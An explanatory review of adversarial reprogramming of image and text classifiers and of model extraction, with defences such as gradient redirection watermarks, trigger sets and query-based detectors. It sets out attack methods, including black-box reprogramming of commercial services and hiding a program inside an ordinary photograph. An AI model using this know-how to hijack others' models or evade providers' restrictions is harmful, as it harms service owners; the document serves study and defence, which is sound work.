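# Adversarial reprogramming of neural networks and hidden watermarks in stolen models

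## How a model is copied through its outputs, and two meanings of reprogramming

Adversarial reprogramming makes a trained neural network perform a task it was never trained for. An outsider learns a single pattern, adds it to every input, and reads the network's usual answers as answers to the new task. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced the technique in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), where they made image classifiers count squares and read handwritten digits.

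Four years later the same word appeared in work on a different problem. Many companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. A customer can send such a service thousands of inputs, record the answers and train a rival model on them. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, showed that the company can respond by slightly altering the probabilities it returns. Under favourable conditions, the rival model then predicts a class the company chose when given an image that only the company knows. They called this "reprogramming the adversary". The image serves as a watermark, a hidden mark by which an owner can later recognise a copy.

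### A classifier and one step of its training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input, it computes one score per class. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Many services return the whole list of probabilities, which security researchers often call the "posterior".

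Suppose a service tells apart three kinds of bird. For a certain photograph the owner's model, the original model, returns 0.7 for sparrow, 0.2 for finch and 0.1 for gull. Someone is training a copy, and at this point the copied model gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for the same photograph. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. If *y* is the list of returned probabilities and *p* the copied model's list, the loss is

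H(y, p) = −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ

which here comes to −(0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.3), or about 1.15. The loss is lowest when the two lists agree. Even then it would be about 0.80 rather than zero, because the original model is itself unsure about the bird.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increased, and a gradient step moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient. If the copied model's three scores were its only weights, the gradient would be *p* − *y*, or (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2). A step of size one would then add 0.4 to the sparrow score and subtract 0.2 from each of the other two. The new probabilities would be roughly 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, and the loss would fall to 0.95. In a real network, the scores depend on millions of weights that all images share, so a step taken on one photograph also changes the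 answers on other photographs, including ones the copier never sent.

Mazeika and colleagues write the same step in a form that matters for everything the owner can do:

step = Σ yᵢ ∇ log pᵢ

Each class has its own direction, ∇ log pᵢ, in which moving the weights makes the copy more confident of that class. The step is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the probability returned for its class. In the bird example, the directions are (0.7, −0.4, −0.3) for sparrow, (−0.3, 0.6, −0.3) for finch and (−0.3, −0.4, 0.7) for gull. Multiplied by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, they add up to (0.4, −0.2, −0.2), as before.

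Suppose the owner instead returns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Sparrow still comes first, so a customer who only wants the name of the bird gets the same answer. But the copier's step becomes (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), so the owner has changed the training of a network it does not control. Gradient redirection, the method of the 2022 paper, chooses such changes to move the copier's steps as far as possible in a direction the owner picked.

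### Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction, or model stealing, means reproducing what a model can do by querying it and training another model on its answers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) classes taking the weights file separately, as direct theft. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted near-perfect copies of fairly simple models, such as decision trees and logistic regressions, from the commercial services of BigML and Amazon.

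For large image classifiers the standard procedure comes from Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*. It is still in use: *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs it as one of two extraction attacks. The copier in this setting knows very little. It has no information about the original model's design or training data, and does not even know what the classes mean. It sees only a list of numbers for each image. It proceeds as follows:

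1. It gathers a large pool of images, for instance from a public collection.
2. It sends them to the service and records the probabilities that come back. The images and their answers together form the "transfer set".
3. It takes a network that someone has already trained on general photographs and trains it further on the transfer set, using the cross-entropy loss above.

Orekondy and colleagues tried this on four classifiers. In one version, the copier queried the classifier with the owner's training images. In another, the copier used 60,000 random images from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. These images were not necessarily related to the owner's task.

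| What the original model classifies | Share of its classes that ImageNet also has | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy of the copy, owner's images | Accuracy of the copy, ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

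The bird result is striking because the copy kept 89% of the original's accuracy even though the copier's queries included almost none of the species in the test. Probabilities over bird species evidently carry usable information even when the picture shows something else. It helped that the copier's network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet. The same researchers also copied a commercial service that recognises facial attributes. Their copies reached 76–82% of the service's performance, for about $30 in query fees.

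Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the experiments and broadly confirmed the results. Their copies scored between 53.5% and 94.8% on five tasks, where the originals scored between 71.1% and 98.1%. They also found that the attack was weaker when the copy's design differed from the original's, when the queries were less varied, or when the service returned only the winning class. Orekondy and colleagues found that a copier kept 76–84% of the accuracy when given only the winning class, and 99% when given probabilities rounded to two decimals. Withholding information slows copying, but it also deprives honest customers of the probabilities.

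How closely the queries resemble the owner's training data can affect the quality of the copy. Mazeika and colleagues compare "distribution-aware" copiers, whose queries show the same sort of thing as that data, with "knowledge-limited" copiers, whose queries do not. When the original was a classifier of 100 everyday categories (the CIFAR-100 dataset) with 75.0% accuracy, related queries produced a copy with 64.5% accuracy and unrelated ones a copy with 55.5%. The copies' accuracies were 91.0% and 89.8% for CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 59.7% and 58.7% for 200 bird species. Mazeika and colleagues call related queries far more effective, but only the CIFAR-100 gap is large. On both CIFAR tasks, the related query set was also roughly three times the size of the unrelated one, so some of the advantage may come from having more queries.

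The other reason is detection. Atli and colleagues built a filter that caught up to 99% of a copier's queries by spotting images foreign to the owner's task. If the copier has images like the owner's own, that filter and the others they considered no longer apply, because the queries look like ordinary use. The 2022 paper therefore assumes a copier who fixes its query set beforehand and sends it in random order, with no telltale pattern. The owner does not know which customer, if any, is copying, so any changes to the answers have to be small enough for every customer to accept.

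Extraction is closely related to distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own models, usually to get a smaller and cheaper one, but the same method can be used without the owner's permission. In textbook distillation, the student has the teacher's raw scores, the true labels and data from the same source. The copier in the Knockoff Nets setting can't count on having any of these. Later work makes the distinction less clear. *Caliber* (2026) considers a service that returns raw scores, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats the early extraction attacks as the technical basis for today's distillation of models through many customer accounts.

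### Watermark pairs and trigger sets

An owner who suspects that a rival's model is a copy usually cannot inspect the model's weights, but can query it like anyone else. The owner can test the model with a watermark pair, which consists of a secret input and the class that a copied model should predict for it. A trigger set is a collection of such pairs for use in one test.

The term comes from Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), whose *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* addresses a different kind of theft, in which the buyer of a trained model passes it on in breach of the licence. They trained the model to give deliberately wrong labels on a chosen set of inputs, the trigger set, while staying accurate on everything else. Their definition allows the marked model to err on ordinary inputs, and to depart from the planted labels on the trigger set, with probability at most ε in each case.

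The test works only if the labels are wrong, or at least arbitrary. If the secret input were a plain photograph of a sparrow and the expected answer "sparrow", every competent classifier would pass. Using more inputs makes a chance pass less likely. A model that is equally likely to choose any of ten classes for an input will match the planted label one time in ten. For three such inputs, the chance of matching all the labels is one in a thousand, provided the matches are independent.

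Adi and colleagues wanted marks that are hard to remove, but they had to exclude thieves with enough computing power and correctly labelled data, who can always train an unmarked model from scratch. Extraction makes this easy because the owner's service supplies the labels. The copier never receives the marked weights. It trains new ones on queries it chooses, which probably will not include secret inputs that look nothing like ordinary data. *DynaMarks* (2022) describes this as a basic limitation of watermarks that rely on outlying inputs.

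The owner does not control the copier's queries, network or training, but it does control the answers the copier uses as training labels. It can alter those answers before sending them, or it can train the original model differently from the start, so that even unaltered answers to ordinary queries pass the mark on to any model trained on them.

### Who reprograms whom

In the 2018 meaning of reprogramming, the adversary is an outsider who wants free use of somebody else's model and changes only the input, by adding a pattern to it. The adversary can read the network's weights while preparing the pattern but cannot alter them, so an input without the pattern gets the same answer as before. Elsayed and colleagues stress the contrast with transfer learning, where a developer adapts a network to a new task by retraining some of its weights.

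In the 2022 meaning, reprogramming does change the weights, through the copier's own training. The owner alters the labels, and the copier trains on them without knowing this. The new behaviour stays in the copied model unless later changes to the weights remove it, and later inputs don't need an added pattern. The 2018 paper also uses "adversary" for the party who does the reprogramming, while the 2022 paper uses it for the copier, whose model is reprogrammed.

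Mazeika and colleagues do not cite the 2018 paper. They build on earlier defences against extraction, particularly prediction poisoning, which also alters the returned probabilities but only to spoil the copier's training. Both kinds of reprogramming broadly aim to make a network do something that the people who trained it did not choose, but they use different algorithms. The 2018 method searches for a pattern to put into a trained network, while the 2022 method searches for labels to feed to a network that is still being trained. The success of the 2018 method is therefore no evidence that the 2022 method will work.

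## Reprogramming a fixed network through its input

To use a trained network for a different task, the attacker in the 2018 method needs two translations. One turns each input of the new task into an input the network accepts, and the other turns the network's answer into an answer to the new task. Elsayed and colleagues write the network as a function *f*, the new task as *g*, and the two translations as *h_f* and *h_g*. The attacker wants

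h_g(f(h_f(x̃))) = g(x̃)

to hold for as many inputs x̃ of the new task as possible. Either translation could be any consistent transformation. In the experiments, the output translation was a fixed table of labels, and the input translation put a small image in the middle of a large frame. All the learning went into the frame.

### How the attacker builds the program

The networks in the experiments were ImageNet classifiers. They took colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, where each pixel has three values on a scale from −1 to 1. The adversarial program, the pattern that the attacker adds to every input, is

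P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

Here *W* is a grid of 299 × 299 × 3 numbers, which the attacker learns. *M* is a mask of the same size, with 0 wherever the small image will go and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two grids entry by entry, so the mask sets the middle of *W* to 0. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. For example, 0 stays 0, 1 becomes 0.76 and 3 becomes 0.995. The attacker can therefore adjust *W* freely and still end up with valid pixel values. Elsayed and colleagues used the mask to keep the middle clear so that readers could see what the program was doing, but the method does not require it.

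The image that goes into the network is

X_adv = X̃ + P

where X̃ is the small image on a full-sized canvas of zeros. Since *P* is zero in the middle and X̃ is zero everywhere else, adding them simply puts the picture in its frame. Every picture gets the same frame.

Before training, the attacker decides which of the network's ImageNet labels will stand for which answers. The choice can be arbitrary, and one answer can have several labels. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who wants to classify photographs of skin lesions and uses the average of the network's scores for six kinds of fish as the score for one kind of lesion.

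The attacker then looks for the *W* that minimises

−log Pr(h_g(y_adv) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

In the first term, y_adv is the correct answer in the new task, h_g(y_adv) is the label or labels standing for it, and Pr is the probability the network gives them. This term is the cross-entropy loss from the copier's training, in the case where the desired answer has a probability of one. It is about 3.9 if the network gives the right label a probability of 0.02, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. The second term is a weight penalty, the sum of the squares of all the entries of *W* multiplied by a constant λ, which was 0.01 or 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty discourages extreme values to reduce overfitting, where a program works on the training images but fails on others.

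The attacker minimises the loss by taking gradient steps, as the copier does, but adjusts *W* rather than the network's weights. To find the gradient, the attacker has to trace the loss back through the network to its input. This requires the network's design and all its weights, which security researchers call "white-box" access. The attacker also needs images from the new task with their correct answers.

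Once the program is finished, the network does almost all of the computation. The attacker only has to put a new image in the frame, send the result to the network and look up the returned label in the table.

### Counting squares with a photograph classifier

The simplest task in the paper was counting squares. Each image measured 36 × 36 pixels and contained one to ten white squares with black borders. Each square measured 9 × 9 pixels and could occupy any of 16 positions. Elsayed and colleagues placed the image at the centre of the 299 × 299 input, where it took up about 1.5% of the area. The surrounding frame had 264,315 adjustable values.

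The first ten ImageNet labels stood for one to ten squares, although the animals they name have nothing to do with those numbers. "Tench" meant one square, "goldfish" two, and so on up to "ostrich", which meant ten.

Suppose a training image contains three squares. The loss is low only if the network outputs "white shark", so the gradient step changes the frame to make that output more likely. The same frame must also work for the next image, which might contain four squares and require "tiger shark". A frame that simply looked like a white shark would work for the first image but fail on the second. Training therefore favours frames that make the network's output depend on what is in the middle.

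For the Inception V3 network, training ran for 100,000 steps of 200 images each. Elsayed and colleagues then tested the reprogrammed network on 100,000 randomly generated images, and it counted the squares correctly in 99.93% of them.

This test is easier than its 100,000 images suggest, because one to ten identical squares can be arranged in 16 positions in only 58,650 ways. Many test images must therefore have been repeats, and most of the arrangements had probably appeared in training. The result shows that one frame can make a photograph classifier separate the ten counts, but it is poor evidence of how well the program works on images that were not in its training data.

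### Results on six networks

The other two tasks had separate test images. MNIST consists of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10, also used in the copying experiments, consists of 32 × 32 colour photographs of things such as aeroplanes and cats. For both tasks, ten ImageNet labels again stood for the ten answers, and Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate program for every combination of network and task. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

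| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet, its original task | Counting squares | MNIST, test images | CIFAR-10, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 78.0% | 99.93% | 97.5% | 69.1% |
| Inception V4 | 80.2% | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 80.4% | 99.94% | 97.4% | 67.2% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 77.8% | 97.63% | 95.3% | 62.1% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 77.0% | 98.43% | 96.6% | 63.0% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 75.6% | 99.66% | 95.0% | 58.6% |

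In the counting task, the best network made about 10 mistakes in 100,000 images and the worst made about 2,400. On MNIST, every network's accuracy on new digits was within 0.6 percentage points of its accuracy on the training digits, so the programs had not just memorised their examples.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. Elsayed and colleagues describe the accuracy as close to that of typical fully connected networks. Every unit in a layer of such a network receives every value from the layer before, and the design takes no account of which pixels are neighbours. The six ImageNet networks are convolutional, so their design does use this information, and convolutional networks trained directly on CIFAR-10 do far better. Even the copied CIFAR-10 classifiers in the 2022 experiments reached about 90%. Overfitting explains little of the shortfall, because the programs scored only 60% to 73% on their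 training images.

A network's accuracy on its original task did not predict how well it could be reprogrammed for a new one. Inception V3 ranked third on ImageNet but first when reprogrammed for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Architecture seems to have mattered more. All three Inception networks beat all three ResNets on CIFAR-10, and the MNIST programs for the two families looked different. Elsayed and colleagues took this as a sign that how a program works depends partly on the network's architecture.

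### Smaller, fainter and hidden programs

An image that is almost entirely frame would look odd, but the attack does not depend on fooling a person. Elsayed and colleagues still tried to make the program less conspicuous, using Inception V3 and the MNIST digits, a combination that had reached 97.5% accuracy without any restriction.

They first reduced the number of pixels the program could occupy. Accuracy was 96% when the program covered 55% of the image, 95% when it covered 24%, and 83% when it covered 5%. The attacker can therefore give up three-quarters of the image and lose two or three percentage points of accuracy, but shrinking the program to a twentieth of the image lowers accuracy by more than 14 points.

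Next they made the program fainter, by capping how far it could change any pixel. In a third test, they hid both the program and the digit inside an ordinary photograph:

1. They scrambled the positions of the digit's pixels, using the same scrambling for every digit, so that the strokes no longer formed a recognisable shape.
2. They put the program in the positions that the digit's pixels did not occupy.
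3. They multiplied the combined pattern by a small constant α, which made the digit as faint as the program.
4. They added the result to a photograph from ImageNet and cut off any values that went outside the permitted range.

In symbols, the faint pattern and the final image are

P_X = α tanh(shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M))

X_adv = clip(X_ImageNet + P_X, [−1, 1])

Elsayed and colleagues ran the second and third tests with limits of 10%, 6% and 3% on the size of the changes. Accuracy ranged from 96% down to 77%. In the hidden version, the image looks very much like the original photograph, but the network's answer depends on a digit that a person cannot see in it. The researchers suggest that more elaborate scrambling or a better choice of photograph could make the attack both more accurate and harder to detect.

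The disguise has a weakness, however, because the attacker used the same photograph for every digit. A person who saw one image would probably notice nothing, but a service that compared its incoming images would find thousands of near-copies of one picture.

### Adversarial examples and transfer learning

Reprogramming grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. A sticker might cause a self-driving car to react to a stop sign that does not exist. Subtle changes to a photograph of an accident might lead an insurer's model to overestimate the damage. The attacker usually starts with one image and searches for a small change that produces a wrong answer, sometimes a particular one chosen in advance.

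This would be useless for counting squares, because the attacker would have to know that an image contained three squares before making the network answer "white shark" for it. With an adversarial program, the attacker needs correct answers only for the training images, and the network can then count the squares in images the attacker has not labeled.

Researchers had already found single patterns that fool networks on many images. One of them, the "adversarial patch", can make many different networks output "toaster" when it appears in front of the camera. A patch only has to produce the same output whatever else is in view, while an adversarial program has to make the output vary correctly with the rest of the image. An adversarial program can also be as strong as the pixel range allows, whereas adversarial examples usually involve changes too small to notice. This difference in strength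 may help explain why training the network on adversarial examples, a standard defence, had almost no effect on reprogramming.

Transfer learning is a routine technique with the same goal as reprogramming. Networks trained on photographs tend to develop similar features in their early layers, such as edge detectors, which are useful for many tasks. A developer can keep those layers and retrain the later ones, or sometimes just train a linear classifier on the network's features. Both methods require access to the inside of the network, to change its weights or at least to read its features during use. Someone using a finished adversarial program only needs to submit images and read the answers.

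*Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes reprogramming as a combination of transfer learning and adversarial attacks. It aims to reuse a network, as transfer learning does, and relies on a specially designed input, as adversarial attacks do. Anyone who is free to retrain the network has little reason to reprogram it, since retraining should give a much better CIFAR-10 classifier than one with 69% accuracy. Reprogramming matters for security when the attacker can't change the network.

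### The feared misuse, and the evidence for it

Elsayed and colleagues considered theft of computation the most direct danger. In their example, a company stores customers' photographs and runs an image classifier on its servers. An attacker might reprogram the classifier to solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and then open many accounts to send spam. They saw another major danger in attackers making a service perform tasks its provider forbids on ethical grounds. They also mentioned that attackers could turn AI assistants into spies or spam bots.

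"Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks" compares the attack with "parasitic computing", in which an outsider exploits quirks of network protocols to make other people's machines solve a problem. The paper acknowledges that the attack differs from ordinary hacking because the attacker gets answers from the neural network but gains no control of the computer that runs it.

Elsayed and colleagues' most far-reaching suggestion concerns recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. Some of these networks can in principle perform any computation. If an attacker found inputs that made such a network add one to a counter, subtract one, and move its attention when the counter reached zero, they could combine these operations into arbitrary programs. Elsayed and colleagues did not test this. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) explain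 in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* that the additive pattern does not apply directly to text, because words can't be changed by arbitrary amounts the way pixel values can. They devised a different way to translate the inputs and used it to reprogram text classifiers.

The 2018 experiments are weak evidence of a practical threat. An attacker who has the weights can usually run the network without the service. Stealing computation makes sense mainly when the service uses a publicly available network, as all six networks in the experiments were, because the attacker can then prepare the program on a private copy. Preparing it also takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 program for Inception V3 took 300,000 steps with 300 images each, or 90 million passes through the network, each with a gradient calculation. The service would have to process at least 90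 million images for the attacker before the stolen computation exceeded the computation used to prepare the program. There may be ways to find a program with less computation, but a small network trained for the purpose would still be a better way to classify such images.

The threat is more serious if the attacker doesn't need the model's weights. Zheng and colleagues note that attackers seldom have them, but an attacker can estimate the gradient from the service's answers alone. The attacker changes the input slightly in random directions, submits each version to the service, and sees which changes lower the loss. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, used this approach on two commercial services, Clarifai and Microsoft Custom Vision. They had Custom Vision train a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, but could not see the classifier's design or weights.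 They then reprogrammed it for a new task, reaching 69.15% accuracy after spending $20.46 on queries. Shepherd, in *Three Paper Thursday*, a review of reprogramming research on a security blog, reports that the new tasks involved medical images and that reprogramming the two services cost less than $24.

These demonstrations by researchers suggest that the attack takes few resources, but they are not evidence that anyone has used it to send spam or evade a provider's rules. Shepherd calls the example of an assistant turned into spyware or a spambot hypothetical. A lack of tools probably isn't holding attackers back, because although Elsayed and colleagues did not release their code, Shepherd found several versions by other people on GitHub.

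"Theft" is also an awkward description of what happens on a paid service, where the attacker pays the normal fee for every query but uses the model in a way the provider did not intend or allow. Some researchers now present such use as a benefit to customers. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) treats reprogramming as a way to adapt a company's hosted model to a customer's task, and its tests include Clarifai and OpenAI's GPT-4o. It describes existing methods as inefficient, costly and possibly ineffective on modern models.

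Searching for a program through queries also leaves traces, because the attacker has to send many nearly identical images. Zheng and colleagues built a detector that looks for this pattern. It stores each account's recent queries and uses a small neural network to convert every image into a short list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. For each new query, it calculates the average distance to the *k* most similar earlier ones. If the average is below a threshold, the service blocks the account. With *k* set to 3, the first three queries go unchecked and the fourth can trigger a block. The attacker then has to open another account to continue.

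Zheng and colleagues found the detector highly effective against attackers who relied on queries alone. An attacker can reduce exposure to detection by preparing the program on a substitute network, then adjusting it to the real one with a few queries. This made the attack more successful and the detector less effective, though the researchers still judged the detector a valuable deterrent. Similar checks might also catch a finished program in use. In the square-counting task, for instance, any two inputs share at least 98% of their pixels.

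## Why input reprogramming works and where it fails

Adding one fixed pattern to every input could never reprogram a linear model, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the input values. Elsayed and colleagues show this by splitting the input into the data x̃ and the program θ, and the weights into the parts v_x and v_θ that multiply them:

score(x̃, θ) = v_x · x̃ + v_θ · θ

score(x̃₁, θ) − score(x̃₂, θ) = v_x · (x̃₁ − x̃₂)

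The second line compares two images that carry the same program, and θ drops out. The program shifts a class's score by the same amount for every image, so an attacker could bias the model towards one class but could not change how it distinguishes between images.

Neural networks differ because they contain nonlinear units. A common kind, the ReLU, computes a weighted sum *u* of its inputs, then outputs *u* if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose *u* lies between −1 and 1 for every image in the new task. A program that adds 2 to *u* keeps the unit switched on for all of them, and one that subtracts 2 keeps it switched off. The program can therefore affect which weights act on the data in successive layers.

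### Rival explanations

Nonlinearity makes reprogramming possible, but it does not explain why ImageNet classifiers read handwritten digits so well. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether digits are enough like photographs for the networks to reuse what they have learned. They scrambled the pixels of the MNIST digits, which removed any resemblance to a photograph, and trained new programs. The six networks classified the scrambled digits with 96.8% to 97.2% accuracy, and four of them did better than on ordinary digits.

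The digits evidently don't need to look like the images the classifier was originally trained on. But scrambling every digit in the same way destroys no information, and a fully connected network would learn the scrambled digits just as easily because it doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours. On CIFAR-10, where the arrangement of pixels matters more, the programs did only about as well as fully connected networks. Reprogramming may therefore make little use of what the classifiers learned about images.

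Training an Inception V3 network to resist ordinary adversarial examples did little to protect it from reprogramming. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed the resistant network to read digits with 97.52% accuracy, against 97.53% for the ordinary version. The only sign of resistance was that they trained the program for the resistant network for 100,000 steps rather than 60,000. If reprogramming exploited the same weakness as ordinary adversarial examples, the training should have helped more.

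Elsayed and colleagues also tried to reprogram untrained networks with random weights. Four of the six scored between 10% and 19% on MNIST, where guessing gives about 10%. Inception V3 reached 45%, and ResNet V2 50 reached 93%, nearly as high as its trained version. They concluded that the original task matters, but added that the random weights may simply have been badly scaled. They could not tell whether these networks had no good programs or the search had failed to find them.

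### When images pull the program in different directions

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, started from their own failed attempt to reprogram a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits to classify Arabic ones. Accuracy stayed at 19%, although the task had looked easier than reprogramming a classifier of animals and objects.

Their explanation concerns the gradients of the individual images. For image *i*, let *gᵢ* list how fast the loss would rise as each value in the frame increased, and let *g* be the average of these lists over all images. If the loss changed in a straight line, the best program would push every value to its limit, −1 or 1, against the sign of *g*. The loss would then fall by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in *g*. This sum is small when different images need opposite changes, because their gradients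 cancel. Zheng and colleagues measure the cancellation with

r = ‖g‖₁ / average of ‖gᵢ‖₁

Suppose a frame has only two values, and the gradients for two images are (0.3, −0.2) and (0.1, −0.4). The average is (0.2, −0.3). Nothing cancels, so *r* is 1. If the second gradient were (−0.3, 0.4), the average would be (0, 0.1) and *r* would fall to about 0.17.

They tried 14 combinations of network, original task and new task, training each program on 5,000 images:

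| Original training | New task | Accuracy after reprogramming |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Arabic or Chinese digits | 90–98% |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 45–49% |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 19–22% |
| None (random weights) | Arabic or Chinese digits | 9–29% |

Across the 14 cases, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with *r* when *r* was measured with the finished program in place, but no significant correlation when *r* was measured before the search for a program. The two networks trained on Chinese digits and tested on Arabic ones had by far the highest initial values of *r*, above 0.9, and still failed.

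Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that the first correlation is unsurprising and that nobody has shown how to use it to predict success. The linear argument points to a further problem, since a linear classifier can also have a large average gradient if its scores favour the wrong classes overall. Correcting that would lower the loss without reprogramming anything. Alignment describes successful cases well without explaining why they succeeded.

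The table supports a simpler generalisation, which Zheng and colleagues also draw. Reprogramming works best when the network has learned a complicated function from a large, varied dataset and the new task is simple. For example, AlexNet, an early image classifier, recognised Arabic digits with 90% accuracy after training on ImageNet but with 22% after training on Chinese digits. The design and the new task were the same, so the original training made the difference, and the similarity of the two digit tasks did not help.

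### The dispute over untrained networks

Zheng and colleagues write that reprogramming "usually fails" on untrained networks, summarising the 2018 results, and their own four tests agree. Englert and Lazić prove that for some random networks it must be possible. Their theorem concerns a network with two layers, *d* inputs and *k* ReLU units:

N(x) = Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x)

Each unit's input weights wⱼ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*, and each output weight aⱼ is +1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The sign of N(x) is the predicted class.

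The new task is an idealised version of sorting noisy black-and-white images. One class has a pattern φ of positive and negative values, all of the same size, and the other class has its exact opposite. To make an example, one takes the pattern for its class, scaled to length ρ, and flips the sign of each value with probability ½ − τ. The task gets harder as τ approaches zero. The theorem has these conditions:

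- The network has no more units than inputs (*k* ≤ *d*), and *k* grows as a power of *d*.
- The length ρ grows more slowly than *d*/√k.
- The difficulty 1/τ grows without limit, but more slowly than √k.

"More slowly" here means slower by some power of *d*. Under these conditions, if *d* is large enough, there is a program whose expected accuracy over the random weights is arbitrarily close to 100%.

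The program in the proof works by switching off the units that push the output towards the wrong class. It subtracts a large amount from each of these units' weighted sums, so that the unit usually outputs zero, and it leaves alone the units that happen to push towards the right class. Since there are at least as many inputs as units, one pattern can set all these shifts separately. The construction uses the network's weights and φ. The proof does not show that an attacker taking gradient steps would find such a program.

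Englert and Lazić then looked for programs in practice, on six standard image networks with random weights. These networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them using a mean and variance recorded during training. In an untrained network the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so the layers do nothing. Englert and Lazić fed each network a single batch of 50 images of random noise, let the layers record the mean and variance, and then froze everything. They also tried combining image and program differently, by enlarging the digit to full size and blending it into the program at a weight of 4.6%.

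Four of their designs also appear in the 2018 experiments. The table gives accuracy on MNIST. When the program is a frame, the digit takes up about a tenth of the image's width.

| Network | Trained, frame (2018) | Untrained, frame (2018) | Untrained, normalised, frame (2022) | Untrained, normalised, blended (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 77.3% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
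| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 33.6% | 72.0% |

The two camps' results are compatible. Reprogramming tends to fail on untrained networks with software libraries' default settings. Zheng and colleagues got 12% on MNIST from an untrained EfficientNet. Englert and Lazić got about 88% from one with a similar architecture, after setting the normalisation layers and using twelve times as many training images. Badly scaled values, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected, therefore probably cause much of the failure. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) later reported that randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can also be reprogrammed to non-trivial performance.

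Training still seems to help, since the trained networks scored higher than the untrained ones in every row of the table. MNIST is also an easy task. On Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the untrained networks scored between 43% and 76% with the same faint blend.

Too much of the wrong training can also make reprogramming harder. Englert and Lazić prove that if a two-layer ReLU network trains indefinitely on two classes that are very easy to separate, the weights of every unit that still matters end up pointing in one of only two directions, which leaves a program almost no options. For any labelling fixed in advance, there are then many new tasks on which no program does much better than guessing. An attacker who picks the labelling after seeing the task might avoid this result. Englert and Lazić left experimental tests of the effect to others, but it is consistent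 with the poor results of the networks that had learned only ten Chinese digits.

### Text, labels alone and DNA

Text needs a different kind of program from images. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, the program replaces each symbol of the new text with a word from the classifier's vocabulary. The choice of word depends on five symbols, the one being replaced and its neighbours. During training, a mathematical approximation blends the candidate words so gradients can reach the program.

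Neekhara and colleagues used this to turn a classifier of questions into a classifier of surnames. The original network sorted questions by what they asked about, such as a person or a place, and its label for questions about people now stood for Portuguese names. The program turned the letters of "Ferreiro" into a meaningless string of words that included "Who" twice, and the network returned the label for a person. Accuracy across five nationalities was 99.2%. A one-layer network about as simple as the program reached only 71.5% when trained directly on the surnames, so the large network accounted for much of the accuracy.

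The same paper has a version for attackers who see only the winning label, not the network's weights or probabilities. The program picks replacement words at random, using probabilities that are adjusted during training. Each choice earns a reward of +1 if the resulting label is right and −1 if it is wrong, and training makes rewarded choices more likely. Accuracy on the surnames fell to 88.9%. This version did worse than the full-access one in all 15 combinations of network and task, and it needed careful tuning.

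Programs can also let a network process a kind of data it wasn't built for. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues learned a small coloured square for each word or DNA base and arranged the squares in sequence to form an image, which an ImageNet classifier then labelled. One task was to find the boundaries between two kinds of region in a gene, using 2,700 training sequences. A reprogrammed vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a series of patches, was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the best network the researchers trained from scratch.

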